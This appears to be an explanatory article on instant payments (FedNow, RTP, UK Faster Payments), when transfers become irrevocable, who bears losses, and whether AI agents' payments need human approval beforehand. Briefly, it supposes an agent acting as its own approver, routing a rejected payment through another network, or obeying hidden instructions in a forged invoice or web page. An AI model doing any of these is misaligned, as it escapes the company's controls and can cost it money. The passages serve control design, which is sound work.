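# Irrevocable instant payments and human approval of transfers started by AI agents

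## How an instant payment runs and where a check can be placed

An instant payment is a bank transfer that reaches the recipient's account within seconds, at any hour of any day. South Korea had the first such system in 2001, followed by the United Kingdom in 2008 and India in 2010, according to *The quest for speed in payments* (2017), an article in the quarterly review of the Bank for International Settlements. The United States now has two: RTP, run by the bank-owned company The Clearing House, and FedNow, which the Federal Reserve opened in 2023. Before these systems, an ordinary transfer typically took a day or more to arrive, and in some countries the sender could revoke it for part of that time. Instant payments removed that delay, so senders have less time to notice a mistake and stop the transfer.

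Those hours matter more now that software can start payments. An AI agent is a program that plans several steps towards a goal and carries them out with tools such as email, company databases and payment interfaces. In *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, a note for the International Monetary Fund, Davidovic and Tourpe (2026) describe a mismatch between agents and payment systems. A payment system follows fixed rules and gives the same result every time, but the language model behind an agent samples its output from probabilities, so the same request can produce different instructions. Davidovic and Tourpe see the danger in letting such a program make irreversible payments with no proper control in between, not in AI itself, which banks have used in payments for more than forty years.

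The usual remedy is to have a person approve each payment that an agent proposes. This assumes that the payment must be checked before the bank releases the money, and that a person must do the checking. The evidence for each claim is different, and someone can accept the first and reject the second.

### From the invoice to the supplier's account

Suppose a furniture maker owes a timber supplier $20,000. An AI agent in the furniture maker's accounts department reads the invoice in an email, finds the matching purchase order and drafts a payment order, which is an instruction to the bank to pay a stated amount to a stated recipient. At this stage, anyone in the department can delete the draft, and a simple program can compare the account number with the one on file for the supplier. The mistakes worth catching are already in the draft, such as an extra zero, a second payment for an invoice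 the company paid last week, or an account number that a thief put into the email.

The agent may also have picked the route. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta wrote in December 2025 that an agent can choose between FedNow, real-time payments and the older batch network, weighing goals such as cost and speed, and then start the transaction. The route affects how much of a mistake the furniture maker can undo later. An agent instructed to pay quickly could give up the right to a reversal without any person having decided to.

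The next step is authorisation. *A glossary of terms used in payments and settlement systems*, from CPMI, a standing committee of central banks, defines this as approval or consent to conduct a transaction. The furniture maker can consent in two ways. A manager can approve this particular payment, or the company can issue a mandate beforehand that authorises payments within stated limits. Davidovic and Tourpe point out that most payment regimes require the bank to trace an order to an authorised instruction from the account holder or a legally recognised agent. That requirement is harder to meet with a mandate, because nobody consented to the particular payment. A mandate also leaves open who bears the loss if the AI agent misread its task.

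Execution is the step at which the furniture maker's bank releases the order to the payment system. Before then, the bank can refuse the order or hold it on suspicion of fraud. Afterwards, neither the furniture maker nor its bank can stop the payment.

The remaining steps take seconds, and the Federal Reserve's *FedNow Service Operating Procedures* (2026) divide them into four stages: validation, response, settlement and notification. FedNow's validation checks include the digital signature, format, message ID and amount. The limit for a single payment rose from $1 million to $10 million in November 2025, according to America's Credit Unions' *4 FedNow service updates you need to know*, so a $20,000 payment passes the amount check unless the sending bank has set its own limit below $20,000. Banks can also turn on a list of blocked accounts and thresholds for unusual account activity.

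None of these tests shows whether the furniture maker owes the money. For example, FedNow's rules on duplicates protect against sending the same message twice. FedNow requires a new identity number on each message, and a bank that gets no response should wait at least 25 seconds, ask for the payment's status, and resend under the old number only if FedNow has no record of it. But if the agent drafts a new order for an invoice the company has already paid, the order gets a new number and goes through.

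In the response stage, the supplier's bank can accept the payment, reject it, or accept it "without posting", which means it takes the money but wants to investigate before crediting the customer. If the bank doesn't answer in time, FedNow rejects the payment. The Federal Reserve's *Asked and answered* (2021), written before the launch, put the planned limit at 20 seconds and expected most payments to settle within a few seconds. This stage is the last chance to keep the payment from settling, and the supplier's bank makes that decision without the furniture maker.

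The payment settles when FedNow debits the sending bank's account at the Federal Reserve and credits the receiving bank's. FedNow then notifies both banks, and the supplier's bank must make the money available immediately, which the Federal Reserve defines as within a few seconds. If the supplier's bank accepts the payment without posting it, the payment still settles, but the supplier has to wait for the money. The bank must report on its investigation by midnight, Eastern time, of the next business day, and must send the money back if it decides to reject the payment. This allows a pause after settlement, but the furniture maker cannot request it, and the supplier's bank has little reason to use it when it sees an ordinary payment from an ordinary customer.

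If the furniture maker discovers a mistake the next morning, its bank can send the supplier's bank a return request for all or part of the money. The Federal Reserve advises banks to send the request within 60 days of settlement. The supplier's bank should answer by the end of the next business day, or within ten business days if it needs to investigate. It may refuse, which ends the process.

### How a batch payment differs

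The same $20,000 could have gone through the Automated Clearing House (ACH), the American network for payrolls and bills, which handles payments in batches. The company or its bank gathers payment orders into a file and sends it at a set time, and the banks settle the whole group together. A clerk can remove a single payment until the file is sent. If the agent drafts its order at 10 a.m. and the file goes out at 4 p.m., the company has six hours to check the order without delaying the payment.

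An instant payment has no such interval unless someone creates one. FedNow rejects messages with a future date, so an instant payment scheduled for Friday has to wait with the company or its bank until then. While it waits, it is like a line in an unsent file. Waiting has drawbacks, especially when the company chose an instant payment for its speed.

ACH also allows a reversal, an entry that draws the money back. *Reversals and Enforcement*, by Nacha, the association that writes the ACH rules, lists the permitted reasons: a duplicate, a wrong recipient, a wrong amount, certain payments to employees who have left, and some date errors. A sender can't reverse a payment because it changed its mind or failed to fund the payment. The reversal must reach the recipient's bank within five banking days after the mistaken payment settles. If a company reverses a payment for a reason that isn't permitted,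 the recipient's bank can return the reversal. The bank has two banking days after the reversal settles to do this for a business account, and about 60 calendar days for a consumer account if the consumer has complained in writing.

The recipient's bank has no obligation to process an ACH reversal and may return it for insufficient funds, according to Nacha's *RMAG Originator Essentials* (2024). The Clearing House's payments newsletter (2021) discusses a company that sent duplicate ACH credits by mistake and reversed one of them. The reversal was returned because the recipient's account did not hold enough money, and the company could try again only within the original five banking days. Neither batch nor instant senders are guaranteed to recover their money, but a batch sender has a right to attempt a reversal on listed grounds, while an instant sender can only ask for the money back.

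The recovery rate (the share of wrongly sent money that comes back once someone finds the error) also depends on who received the money. A timber supplier that hopes for another order next month will probably return a duplicate $20,000 whichever network carried it. A thief will empty the account, so a reversal three days later will recover nothing. The batch network's larger advantage over an instant one may therefore be the hours before the file is sent, when someone can still stop the payment.

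### Irrevocability and settlement finality

"Irrevocable" and "final" mean different things, though people often use them interchangeably. A payment order is irrevocable when the sender no longer has the right to cancel it. Settlement is final when the transfer between the two banks is legally complete and cannot be reversed. The CPMI glossary combines the two ideas by defining final settlement as an "irrevocable and unconditional transfer" at "a legally defined moment". It contrasts this with a provisional transfer, which a party still has the right to revoke.

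European law has separate rules for revocation and insolvency. Under Article 5 of the European Union's *Directive 98/26/EC* (1998), each payment system's rules set a moment after which neither a participant nor a third party may revoke an order. Article 3 covers the failure of a bank. Orders that entered the system before insolvency proceedings opened remain enforceable and bind third parties, so a liquidator cannot withdraw them.

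In Britain and India, the recipient gets the money within seconds, but the banks settle among themselves later, in batches, according to *The quest for speed in payments*. Until they settle, the recipient's bank has advanced its own money and carries the risk that the sender's bank will fail. The sender may lose the ability to revoke the payment well before settlement between the banks is final. In Mexico and Sweden, and on FedNow, the banks settle each payment as the recipient receives it.

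These arrangements look the same to the furniture maker, which cannot take the money back under any of them, but the distinction matters for what a payment system could change. Finality protects banks from one another. If settled payments could be reversed when a bank failed, other banks might run short of money and fail too, which is a strong reason not to change finality. A hold before execution leaves finality intact, and so does a later refund, because a refund is a new payment in the opposite direction. When a bank agrees to a return request on FedNow, the money goes back through the same stages as any other payment, and the original transfer stands. A lawsuit to recover the money is likewise a new claim and does not cancel the original transfer.

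So an agent's mistake is costly because the sender cannot cancel the payment and the recipient is unlikely to return the money, not because of finality alone.

### One party prepares, another approves

Long before AI, banks used maker-checker control, also called the four-eyes principle, to catch bad payment orders. One person prepares a transaction and a different person approves it, and neither can complete it alone. The second person may notice an error that the first one missed, and a dishonest employee needs an accomplice. *Wire Transfer Internal Controls*, a guide from the US credit union regulator, NCUA, tells examiners to confirm that duties are separate, for example that credit unions with many employees separate initiating a wire transfer from approving it.

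An AI agent fits easily into the maker's role, but problems arise if it can also act as the checker. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026), from a trade publication on payments, warns that a company which gives an AI access to email, procurement, accounting software and payment systems can collapse decades of financial controls into one identity. The accounting records could still show a preparation and an approval, even though the agent did both. To prevent that, the company has to withhold the approver's credentials from the agent. It also has to let the checker see the evidence, because a manager who reads only the agent's summary will miss whatever the agent misread.

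In traditional maker-checker control, a person checks a payment before it is executed. This combines a claim about when the check happens with a claim about who does it. There was little reason to separate the two while people also prepared the payments.

Davidovic and Tourpe see a strong case for mechanisms that can interrupt a payment before it is final, because errors may be difficult or impossible to reverse afterward. PYMNTS's *Your Bank’s AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip* (2026) reported in August that Singapore's central bank similarly wants banks to check an agent's identity, permissions and risk limits before the agent moves money; a computer can check all three.

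Davidovic and Tourpe recommend human approval or intervention for high-risk and high-value transactions, but they warn that a person in the loop is not sufficient alone, particularly when failures come quickly or in clusters. Their own design relies heavily on software and has three layers. In the top layer, the agent interprets what the user wants and proposes a payment. The middle layer checks the proposal against fixed rules, such as spending limits and permitted recipients, and rejects it or sends it back if it fails. The bottom layer settles payments that pass, without reinterpreting them. People write the rules but need not review every payment.

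Davidovic and Tourpe present this as a framework for thinking about payment systems, not as a tested product. It shows that a control before execution can be automatic. It is harder to settle whether an automatic control is good enough. A rule about known suppliers and maximum amounts would stop a payment to a stranger, but it would allow a second $20,000 payment to the timber supplier if nobody had written a rule about duplicates. A manager might remember having paid that invoice, but might also miss the duplicate if it was the eightieth payment to approve that afternoon.

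### What a check before execution is worth

A simple calculation shows when checking a payment before execution is worthwhile and when a later review works as well or better. Suppose a payment of amount *A* has probability *p* of being wrong, and an error puts the whole amount at risk. Without any check, the expected loss per payment is *p × A*.

Approval before execution catches a share *d* of the errors, and the money in those cases never leaves. The expected loss falls to *p × A × (1 − d)*. Review after execution catches a share *q*, but the company then has to get the money back and succeeds only at the recovery rate *r*, so the expected loss is *p × A × (1 − q × r)*. Subtracting one from the other gives the extra loss that approval prevents, compared with review:

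*p × A × (d − q × r)*

Suppose one payment in a thousand is wrong (*p* = 0.001), the amount is $20,000, approval catches 60 percent of errors (*d* = 0.6), and review catches 90 percent (*q* = 0.9). Review gets the higher rate because a reviewer has more time and can compare the payment with later bank statements and complaints. These numbers are hypothetical.

| Expected loss per payment | Recovery rate 0.9 | Recovery rate 0.1 |
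|---|---|---|
| No check | $20.00 | $20.00 |
| Approval only | $8.00 | $8.00 |
| Review only | $3.80 | $18.20 |
| Extra loss prevented by approval, compared with review | −$4.20 | +$10.20 |

Review happens after the money has gone, but it still does better than approval by $4.20 per payment when 90 percent of the money comes back. Approval does better by $10.20 when only 10 percent comes back. With these catch rates, the two do equally well at a recovery rate of two thirds, which is *d* divided by *q*. Whether it is better to check before or after payment therefore depends on the recovery rate. Irrevocability alone doesn't settle the question, because an honest recipient may return money that the sender had no right to demand.

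Checks also cost money. If approving a payment costs $3 more than reviewing it, then at the low recovery rate approval saves more than the extra $3 only on payments above about $5,900 ($3 / (0.001 × 0.51)). At the high recovery rate, approval isn't worth the extra cost for a payment of any size, because review's advantage grows with the payment.

A company can use both approval and review. If review still catches 90 percent of the errors that get past approval, adding approval to an existing review saves another $2.28 per payment at the high recovery rate and $10.92 at the low one. That assumption is optimistic, because errors that one check misses are likely to be harder to spot.

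The formula applies in the same way whether the check is done by a manager, a fixed rule or a second AI model, since each has some catch rate and some cost. It can therefore support the claim about timing, but not the claim that the checker must be a person. That claim would need evidence that people catch more of the errors that matter, or another reason to have a human approver, such as having somebody to hold responsible.

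The formula also treats each payment as independent, so it leaves out part of the value of review. An agent that misreads one supplier's invoices will probably misread the next supplier's too. A reviewer who finds the first mistake soon enough may prevent the next ten, even if the first payment can't be recovered. With instant payments, an agent could send all eleven before anyone opens the report.

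## FedNow and RTP in the United States

Payments on FedNow are much larger on average than those on RTP, the other American instant payment system. Digital Transactions (2026) reported that in the first quarter of 2026, FedNow processed 2.7 million payments worth $271.3 billion and RTP processed 128 million worth $480 billion. The average payment was therefore about $100,000 on FedNow and $3,750 on RTP.

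With the hypothetical error and catch rates used earlier and a 10 percent recovery rate, approval before execution prevents about $51 more loss than later review on the average FedNow payment, but about $1.90 more on the average RTP payment. If approval costs $3 more than review, it is worth the money for the average FedNow payment but not for the average RTP payment. But both networks carry payments of many sizes, so a company would do better to base its approval rule on the amount than on the network.

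### The messages in a FedNow payment

The furniture maker's bank starts the $20,000 payment by sending FedNow a message called a customer credit transfer. The bank time-stamps the message, and within 20 seconds of that time FedNow has to check the message, get an answer from the supplier's bank and settle the payment, or else reject it.

Once the message passes FedNow's checks, FedNow sends the details to the supplier's bank in a request for confirmation. Under the Federal Reserve Banks' *Operating Circular No. 8* (2022), which sets the contract terms for FedNow, this request does not execute the payment, so the supplier's bank can still refuse the payment. The Reserve Banks have revised the circular several times since 2022. The latest version took effect on 1 April 2026, according to the Reserve Banks' list of documents in force, *Operating Circulars*.

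Under the Federal Reserve's April 2026 procedures, each bank reserves between one and five seconds for its answer, and FedNow forwards a payment only if at least that much of the 20-second limit remains. Reserving five seconds gives the bank's screening software longer to run but makes a slow payment more likely to time out. Even the full 20 seconds would be too short for a person to investigate a payment, so in practice software has to answer.

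If the supplier's bank accepts the payment, FedNow checks the time again and settles. If the bank rejects it, the payment ends. The bank may accept without posting only if it has reasonable cause to believe that the supplier has no right to the money or that the law forbids the payment. After investigating, it can credit the supplier, reject the payment and return the money, or block the money where the law requires that. If the law might forbid both paying the supplier and returning the money, the bank can also report that the investigation is still open.

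Settlement becomes final when FedNow records the debit and credit or when it sends notice of the credit to the supplier's bank, whichever comes first. After FedNow has notified both banks, the supplier's bank can choose to send a message confirming that it has credited the supplier. The furniture maker may therefore know that the money has left its account without knowing whether the supplier has received it.

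An AI agent that keeps the company's payment records could misread these messages because both use the same status code. If the rejection comes from FedNow, no money has moved. If it comes from the supplier's bank after that bank accepted the payment without posting it, the payment has already settled and the money has to come back as a separate payment. An agent that treats the two alike might pay the invoice again while the first $20,000 is still at the supplier's bank.

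These are the main limits in the April 2026 procedures:

| What the limit covers | Limit |
|---|---|
| Time from the message's time stamp to settlement or rejection | 20 seconds |
| Time reserved for the recipient's bank to answer | 1 to 5 seconds, chosen by that bank |
| Largest single payment on the network | $10 million |
| Largest single payment if the sending bank keeps the default setting | $100,000 |
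| Investigation after accepting without posting | Midnight Eastern time on the next business day, unless the law prevents a decision |

The ABA Banking Journal (2025) reported that the increase to $10 million was the second of 2025 and quoted a Federal Reserve official on the growing demand for instant payments. The default limit has more effect on an agent's mistakes than the maximum does. A bank that keeps the $100,000 default will block a $20,000 payment that an agent mistakenly enters as $200,000, but not a $2,000 payment entered as $20,000.

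### When the sender loses the right to cancel

The rules on cancellation come from Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on bank transfers that the American states have enacted. Article 4A treats a transfer as a chain of separate payment orders. The furniture maker gives an order to its bank, the bank gives one to a Federal Reserve Bank, and the Reserve Bank gives one to the supplier's bank. A sender's right to cancel an order depends on whether the receiving bank has accepted it.

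Under section 4A-209, a bank in the middle of the chain accepts an order by executing it, which means issuing its own order to carry it out. The furniture maker's bank does this when it sends the customer credit transfer to FedNow. Under section 4A-211, a sender can cancel an order if the notice reaches the bank in time for the bank to act before accepting the order. So the furniture maker can cancel while its order is waiting at the bank, but loses that right when the bank sends the transfer, a few seconds before settlement is final. During those seconds, the bank can't count on stopping the payment either, because the 2022 circular relieves the Reserve Banks of any obligation to cancel an order.

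Acceptance works differently for the supplier's bank, which is at the end of the chain. Under Section 4A-209, the recipient's bank accepts a payment order when the first of several listed events occurs. One of these events is receiving full payment for the order. Subpart C of Regulation J, the federal regulation for FedNow, determines when that happens. According to eCFR's *Funds Transfers Through the FedNow Service* (2022), the Reserve Bank pays the supplier's bank when it credits that bank's account or sends it the payment order, whichever is earlier. The supplier's bank therefore ordinarily accepts the order at settlement.

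Subpart C adopts Article 4A as federal law for FedNow and overrides state law where the two conflict. It also requires the recipient's bank to pay the recipient immediately, which Article 4A does not. In an example from the official commentary, a bank that accepts a payment at 10 a.m. and makes the money available at 5 p.m. has broken the rule, although the recipient can't sue it under this provision. The supplier's bank therefore has no general right to hold money it has accepted while someone reviews the payment.

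"Accept without posting" is based on an exception in section 210.44(b)(3) of Regulation J. If the supplier's bank has reasonable cause for suspicion and notifies its Reserve Bank that it needs more time, it has not legally accepted the payment order, even though it has received the money. The eCFR commentary gives possible sanctions violations and suspected fraud as examples.

This may also give the sender a better chance of cancelling. Since the supplier's bank hasn't accepted the order, the rule on cancellation before acceptance could still apply, perhaps until the following night. The 2022 circular allows for this, since it requires the supplier's bank to refund the money promptly if it rejects the payment or if the payment "is canceled". But the sender's position is uncertain, because the supplier's bank received its order from the Reserve Bank, not from the furniture maker's bank, and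 the circular leaves the effect of a cancellation message to section 4A-211. The furniture maker also gets this chance only if software at the supplier's bank has found something suspicious.

### What a return request can do

After the supplier's bank accepts the payment, section 4A-211 allows cancellation only if two conditions are met. The bank must agree, unless the payment system's rules allow cancellation without its agreement. The payment must also have been unauthorised, a duplicate, sent to someone with no right to it, or larger than the recipient was due.

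Many mistakes by an AI agent would qualify, such as paying the same invoice twice or adding a zero. The furniture maker has no listed ground if the agent pays a genuine invoice two weeks early, or pays for timber that the manager meant to reject as damp, because it owed the money or at least had a real dispute about it. It could still ask the supplier to return the money as a favour.

The Reserve Banks forward a return request to the supplier's bank without judging its merits. Under the 2022 circular, the supplier's bank must make reasonable efforts to help investigate the problem and put it right, but it has no duty to return the money. If the sender suspects fraud, its bank can mark the request as fraud-related. The request then also serves as a fraud report, and the usual advice to send it within 60 days does not apply.

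The supplier's bank takes a risk if it agrees to cancel the payment. It can recover the money from the supplier only as far as the law of mistake and restitution allows, the same law Citibank relied on after its mistaken Revlon payment. If the supplier has spent the money, the bank could refund the furniture maker and then fail to collect. Section 4A-211 reduces this risk by making the sender liable for the bank's losses and legal costs when the bank agrees to a cancellation. However, the circular allows the sender's bank to disclaim that liability in the return request, which gives the supplier's bank less reason to agree.

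The sender has a somewhat stronger claim when the payment began with a request for payment. The supplier's bank sends this message through FedNow to ask the furniture maker's bank for money, and the furniture maker then decides whether to pay. The supplier's bank warrants that the request has a legitimate purpose, which for a business means a current sale or an amount the payer owes or has agreed to pay. If the furniture maker's bank investigates and finds that the request was illegitimate, it has 95 days from settlement to claim the money back, and the supplier's bank should answer within 20 business days. Poor goods or late delivery would not normally breach the warranty, and the banks have to settle any remaining dispute outside FedNow.

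The warranty could be useful to a company that uses AI agents, since no bank vouches for an emailed invoice, which could be forged. The company could let its agent pay new suppliers only in response to requests for payment. But it would need to be careful with automatic approval of these requests, which the Federal Reserve's procedures allow a bank and its customer to turn on. With automatic approval, a false request could be paid before any person or agent had examined it.

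### How RTP differs

An RTP payment follows much the same path. The payer's bank creates a credit transfer, the network validates and forwards it, and the recipient's bank accepts it and makes the money available immediately, according to Corporate One (2020), an institution that serves credit unions. The recipient's bank can reject the payment for reasons listed in the RTP rules. The network runs at all hours, and settlement is final. The Clearing House limits each payment to $10 million, the same as FedNow's limit.

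Like FedNow, RTP lets a bank send another bank a message requesting a return of funds, but the message does not itself reverse the payment. The Clearing House's *Document Library* lists guidelines and suggested practices for these requests, and a July 2024 rules interpretation on returning money after a bank has accepted a payment.

The Federal Reserve's Regulation J governs FedNow and has the force of federal law. RTP belongs to a private company, so its operating rules bind the participating banks by contract, alongside Article 4A as enacted by the states. This difference matters most for consumers, because Section 4A-108 removes a transfer from Article 4A if the federal law on consumer payments governs any part of it. Regulation J applies Article 4A's terms to consumers' FedNow payments anyway, except where they conflict with that federal law. For consumers' RTP payments, the network's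 own rules have to apply those terms.

RTP's rules also cover companies that pay on behalf of others, which could include a firm that offers AI agents and sends its customers' money from its own account. Payment messages must give the legal names of the real payer and recipient, according to *RTP Rule Updates Coming June 16th* (2025), and banks had until April 2026 to comply fully. FedNow allows similar arrangements if the firm acts for the real payer and holds an account at a participating bank. On either network, the payer's name can identify the furniture maker but doesn't show whether a manager or a program decided to pay.

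### Who bears the loss when the agent had valid credentials

Suppose the furniture maker gives its AI agent a login that can submit payment orders. The agent reads a forged invoice and sends $20,000 to a thief. The thief's bank refuses the return request because the account is empty. The furniture maker then asks its own bank for a refund.

Section 4A-202 gives the bank two ways to hold the company to the payment. The first applies if the company authorised the order, either directly or under the law of agency, which determines when one party's acts bind another. A company that set up software to decide which invoices to pay will struggle to show that it did not authorise the payment, even though the software made a mistake about the invoice.

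The second way applies even if the order was unauthorised. Banks and business customers usually agree on a security procedure, such as a password combined with a code from a device. The company must pay for any order that passes the procedure, provided the procedure is a commercially reasonable protection against unauthorised orders. To hold the company to the order, the bank must also show that it acted in good faith and followed both the procedure and any written instructions from the customer restricting which orders it may accept. An agent with valid credentials will pass the procedure because it checks where an order came from, not whether the order makes sense.

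Section 4A-203 contains a narrow exception that lets the company recover if it proves that the order did not come, directly or indirectly, from someone it had entrusted with payments, or from someone who gained access to its payment systems or obtained security information from a source it controlled. The company's fault is irrelevant. If a thief steers the company's own agent with a forged invoice, the exception seems not to apply, because the attack worked through the company's systems. However, Article 4A was not written with language models in mind, and a court might rule differently.

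The mismatch between the supplier's name and the thief's account number may not help the sender either. Under section 4A-207, the recipient's bank may rely on the account number even if the name belongs to somebody else, provided the bank does not know that the two conflict. A business sender can avoid this rule only if it had no notice that the bank might rely on the number, and banks can put that notice in their customer agreements.

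So the company will usually bear the loss, but it can change this in advance. It could instruct its bank in writing to refuse any order above $5,000 from the agent's login unless a manager has also approved it. If the bank then accepted a $20,000 order without that approval, it could not hold the company to the order just because the order had passed the security procedure. The company and bank could also agree on a procedure for detecting errors, such as a check for duplicates. Under section 4A-205, the bank may have to bear the loss if the company followed that procedure and the bank would have caught the error by doing the same.

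A company that turns down a second approver can be left to bear the loss from a fraudulent payment. In 2010, thieves used a stolen login to send $440,000 from the BancorpSouth account of Choice Escrow, a Missouri company. The bank had offered a system in which one user would create each payment and another would approve it, but Choice Escrow had declined. In 2014, a federal appeals court held that the company had to bear the loss. A company that gives an AI agent sole control of payments after refusing a second approver would face a similar argument.

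None of this requires the second approver to be human. Article 4A's examples of security procedures include codes, encryption and callbacks, which machines or people can carry out. A court would ask whether the procedure was reasonable for that customer, considering the usual size and frequency of its payments and what similar banks and customers use. If most companies with AI agents came to require a manager's approval for large payments, that common practice would favour human approval, and a bank that did not offer it could have trouble defending its procedure.

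The same approach applies between the banks and FedNow. Under the Federal Reserve Banks' 2022 circular, a bank that turns down a commercially reasonable security procedure and chooses another must honour any message sent in its name that passes the chosen procedure, even if the message was unauthorised. According to the circular, these procedures do not detect errors in a message's content. A bank can appoint a service provider to send messages for it, and those messages count as the bank's own. The provider may use one set of credentials for several banks. A faulty AI agent at such a provider could therefore send wrong payments for more than one bank, and each bank would have to pay for those sent in its name.

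### Consumers and Regulation E

Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, gives consumers more protection by limiting their losses from unauthorised transfers. A consumer who reports a lost or stolen card or password within two business days of learning about it loses at most $50. The limit rises to $500 for a later report, and there may be no limit on transfers that occur more than 60 days after the bank sends a statement showing the first unauthorised transfer.

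A consumer's right to a refund still applies to a FedNow payment, although the payment stays irrevocable between the banks. In the eCFR commentary's example, the consumer's bank must pay the refund even if it has no right to reverse the payment or get its own money back. Banks therefore have a stronger reason to stop suspicious payments before execution when the customer is a consumer than when it is a business.

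The protection may not cover a mistake by the consumer's own AI agent. Regulation E defines an unauthorised transfer as one made by another person without actual authority and with no benefit to the consumer. The definition excludes transfers by anyone the consumer gave a card, password or other means of access, until the consumer notifies the bank that this person no longer has permission. Under the official interpretation, this exclusion applies even when the person goes beyond what the consumer allowed. For example, a man who gives his nephew his bank login to pay the rent bears the loss if the nephew uses it to buy a motorcycle.

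A bank could argue that an AI agent is like the nephew, and that a consumer who gave it the login must pay when it buys the wrong thing or sends rent to the wrong landlord. The comparison isn't exact, because Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation, and software is neither. But this may not help the consumer, because if no other person made the transfer, a court might decide that the consumer made it, using the agent as a tool. The company that runs the agent might also count as the person with access.

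Fraud is harder to classify. A transfer is unauthorised if a thief obtained the consumer's login through fraud and then used it. But a thief can also trick the agent into paying by hiding instructions in a web page, without ever obtaining the login. The consumer could then argue that the thief made the transfer, while the bank could argue that it came from an agent the consumer had chosen to trust. Until courts or regulators settle the question, neither can be sure who will bear the loss. This uncertainty may give banks a reason to keep outside agents away from customers' accounts, as some US banks now do.

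### Whether the sender's tools leave time for a person

FedNow gives sending banks several ways to limit losses. The simplest is a maximum payment size. A bank can also set account activity thresholds, which cap the number of payments or the total amount that one account can send in a chosen period. When a bank signs up to send payments, FedNow sets three default caps on total amounts, which the bank's authorised staff can change at any time.

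The thresholds are useful against an agent that repeats a mistake. Suppose the furniture maker's agent sends eleven $20,000 payments to the wrong suppliers. A limit on single payments would let all eleven through. With a $60,000 daily cap on the account, the first three would go through and FedNow would reject the fourth. The cap also applies to correct payments, so on a busy day it might stop the company from paying suppliers it owes.

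FedNow allows only a limited time to check a payment against the thresholds and the list of blocked accounts. If a check takes too long, FedNow skips it, records a warning and lets the payment continue, according to the Federal Reserve's procedures. The bank can look up the warning later, but the payment may already have settled by then. A bank that wants to be sure a check is done has to run it on its own systems before it sends the payment message.

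Network Intelligence, the newest tool, lets a bank request data about the recipient's account, drawn from that account's FedNow activity, before sending a payment. Federal Reserve Financial Services announced a launch on 28 April 2026 for early adopters. The data could help a bank notice that a supposed timber supplier's account looks unusual, but the bank still has to decide what to do.

FedNow's own tools can reject a payment but can't hold it for a person to review. A manager can look at a rejected payment afterwards, and the bank can resend it in a new message, but this works only if the agent can't get around the rejection. FedNow's thresholds count only FedNow payments, so an agent that can also use RTP or ACH might send the money that way instead. A limit on all of a company's payments has to apply before the agent chooses a network.

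A person can take as long as necessary to approve a payment before the bank sends the message, because FedNow's 20-second clock has not started. Under section 4A-212, a bank has no duty to accept a customer's payment order unless it has agreed to do so. The bank could therefore hold the furniture maker's order for an hour while a manager reads the invoice, if its agreement with the company allows the delay.

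### The proposal to allow intermediary banks

FedNow payments may soon pass through more banks. Regulation J currently allows only two US banks in a transfer besides the Reserve Banks, which in practice restricts FedNow to domestic payments. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve Board proposed letting participants send payments through other intermediary banks. According to the proposal, *Collection of Checks and Other Items by Federal Reserve Banks*, FedNow could then carry the American part of a cross-border payment. Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's older system for large transfers, has allowed this for decades.

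Suppose the furniture maker buys timber from a company in Canada. The furniture maker's bank could send the money over FedNow to a second American bank, which would pass it on to the supplier's bank in Canada by another route. The duty to pay the recipient immediately would not apply to the Canadian bank, because that bank would not have accepted the payment over FedNow. The proposal would also clarify that only a recipient's bank that receives the order over FedNow gets the extra time to investigate under section 210.44(b)(3), so the American intermediary would not get it.

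The slower foreign part of the transfer might give a bank a few hours to stop a mistaken payment, but after that, recovery would probably be harder. The furniture maker's bank could send a FedNow return request to the American intermediary. The Canadian bank would be outside FedNow, so the intermediary would have to pursue the money there. Under section 4A-211, cancelling an order that an intermediary has already executed also requires cancelling the order the intermediary sent to the next bank.

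The Federal Register (2026) published the proposal on 10 April, and the public comment period ended on 9 June, according to congress.wiki (2026). On 10 July 2026 Regulation J still banned other intermediaries, so the change was not yet in force. RTP's 2025 rules are stricter. They prohibit extra intermediaries in payments made on another party's behalf, and they bar banks from changing payment details to make a cross-border payment look domestic.

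## UK Faster Payments and Brazil's Pix: delays and refunds added to instant payment systems

Like the American systems, Britain's Faster Payments and Brazil's Pix, which the Brazilian central bank launched in November 2020, give the sender no general right to take a payment back. Fraudsters exploited this in both countries, but neither country slowed ordinary payments in response. Britain let the sender's bank hold a suspect payment and made banks refund people tricked into paying fraudsters. Brazil let the recipient's bank freeze money after it arrives and built a system for tracing and returning it. These measures were designed for fraud, so most of them don't help when an AI agent makes a mistake and no fraud is involved.

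### When a British payment becomes irrevocable

Under regulation 83 of *The Payment Services Regulations 2017*, customers cannot revoke a payment order once their bank has received it. In the United States, the furniture maker could still cancel an order that was waiting at its bank. A British furniture maker needs its bank's agreement to cancel once its agent has submitted the order, even if the money hasn't moved yet. Larger companies can negotiate a different rule with their banks.

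The right to cancel can end even earlier if the order goes through a payment initiation service, a company that starts payments from a customer's bank account with the customer's consent. AI agents can use such services to pay directly from an account, according to the law firm Freshfields' *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026). Once the customer has consented to the service starting a payment, they can't revoke the order. This rule is easy to apply when a person consents to one payment at a time, but less so if the furniture maker gave a single consent covering a year of invoices. It is then less clear when the company would lose the right to cancel any one of them.

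A company can keep the legal right to cancel a payment by scheduling it for a later date, though it gives up the speed of an instant payment. If the agent submits an order on Monday for payment on Wednesday, the company can revoke it until the end of Tuesday. The bank stores the order until Wednesday because Faster Payments accepts payments only when they are due, according to *Faster Payments System Principles* (2026), a guide from Pay.UK, which operates the system. The furniture maker could tell its agent to schedule every payment two days ahead, and a manager or a program could check the pending payments each afternoon.

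Unless the payment is set for a future date, the furniture maker's bank normally sends it at once and reports the outcome within 15 seconds. The recipient's bank can accept the payment, accept it but credit the money later, or reject it. The banks settle with one another three times each banking day, and each keeps enough cash at the Bank of England to cover the most it is allowed to owe.

If the agent gets the account number wrong, the furniture maker has little claim against its bank. Under regulation 90 of *The Payment Services Regulations 2017*, a bank that sends the money to the account number on the order has executed the order correctly. It must still make reasonable efforts to recover the money, and the recipient's bank must cooperate. If the money can't be recovered, the furniture maker can ask its bank in writing for the information it needs to claim the money from the recipient.

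British banks follow a shared procedure called Credit Payment Recovery for payments sent to the wrong account. Nationwide promises in *I've paid the wrong account* to contact the recipient's bank within two working days, and that bank then has 18 working days to respond. Nationwide does not guarantee that the customer will get the money back. Griffin, a British bank, gives the recipient 15 working days to dispute the claim, according to its page *Credit payment recovery*. A dishonest recipient can use that time to move the money unless the bank freezes it.

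A check before payment can prevent some of these errors. British banks use a service called Confirmation of Payee to compare the name the payer entered with the name on the recipient's account. This can catch a wrong account number, but not an extra zero on a payment to the right supplier.

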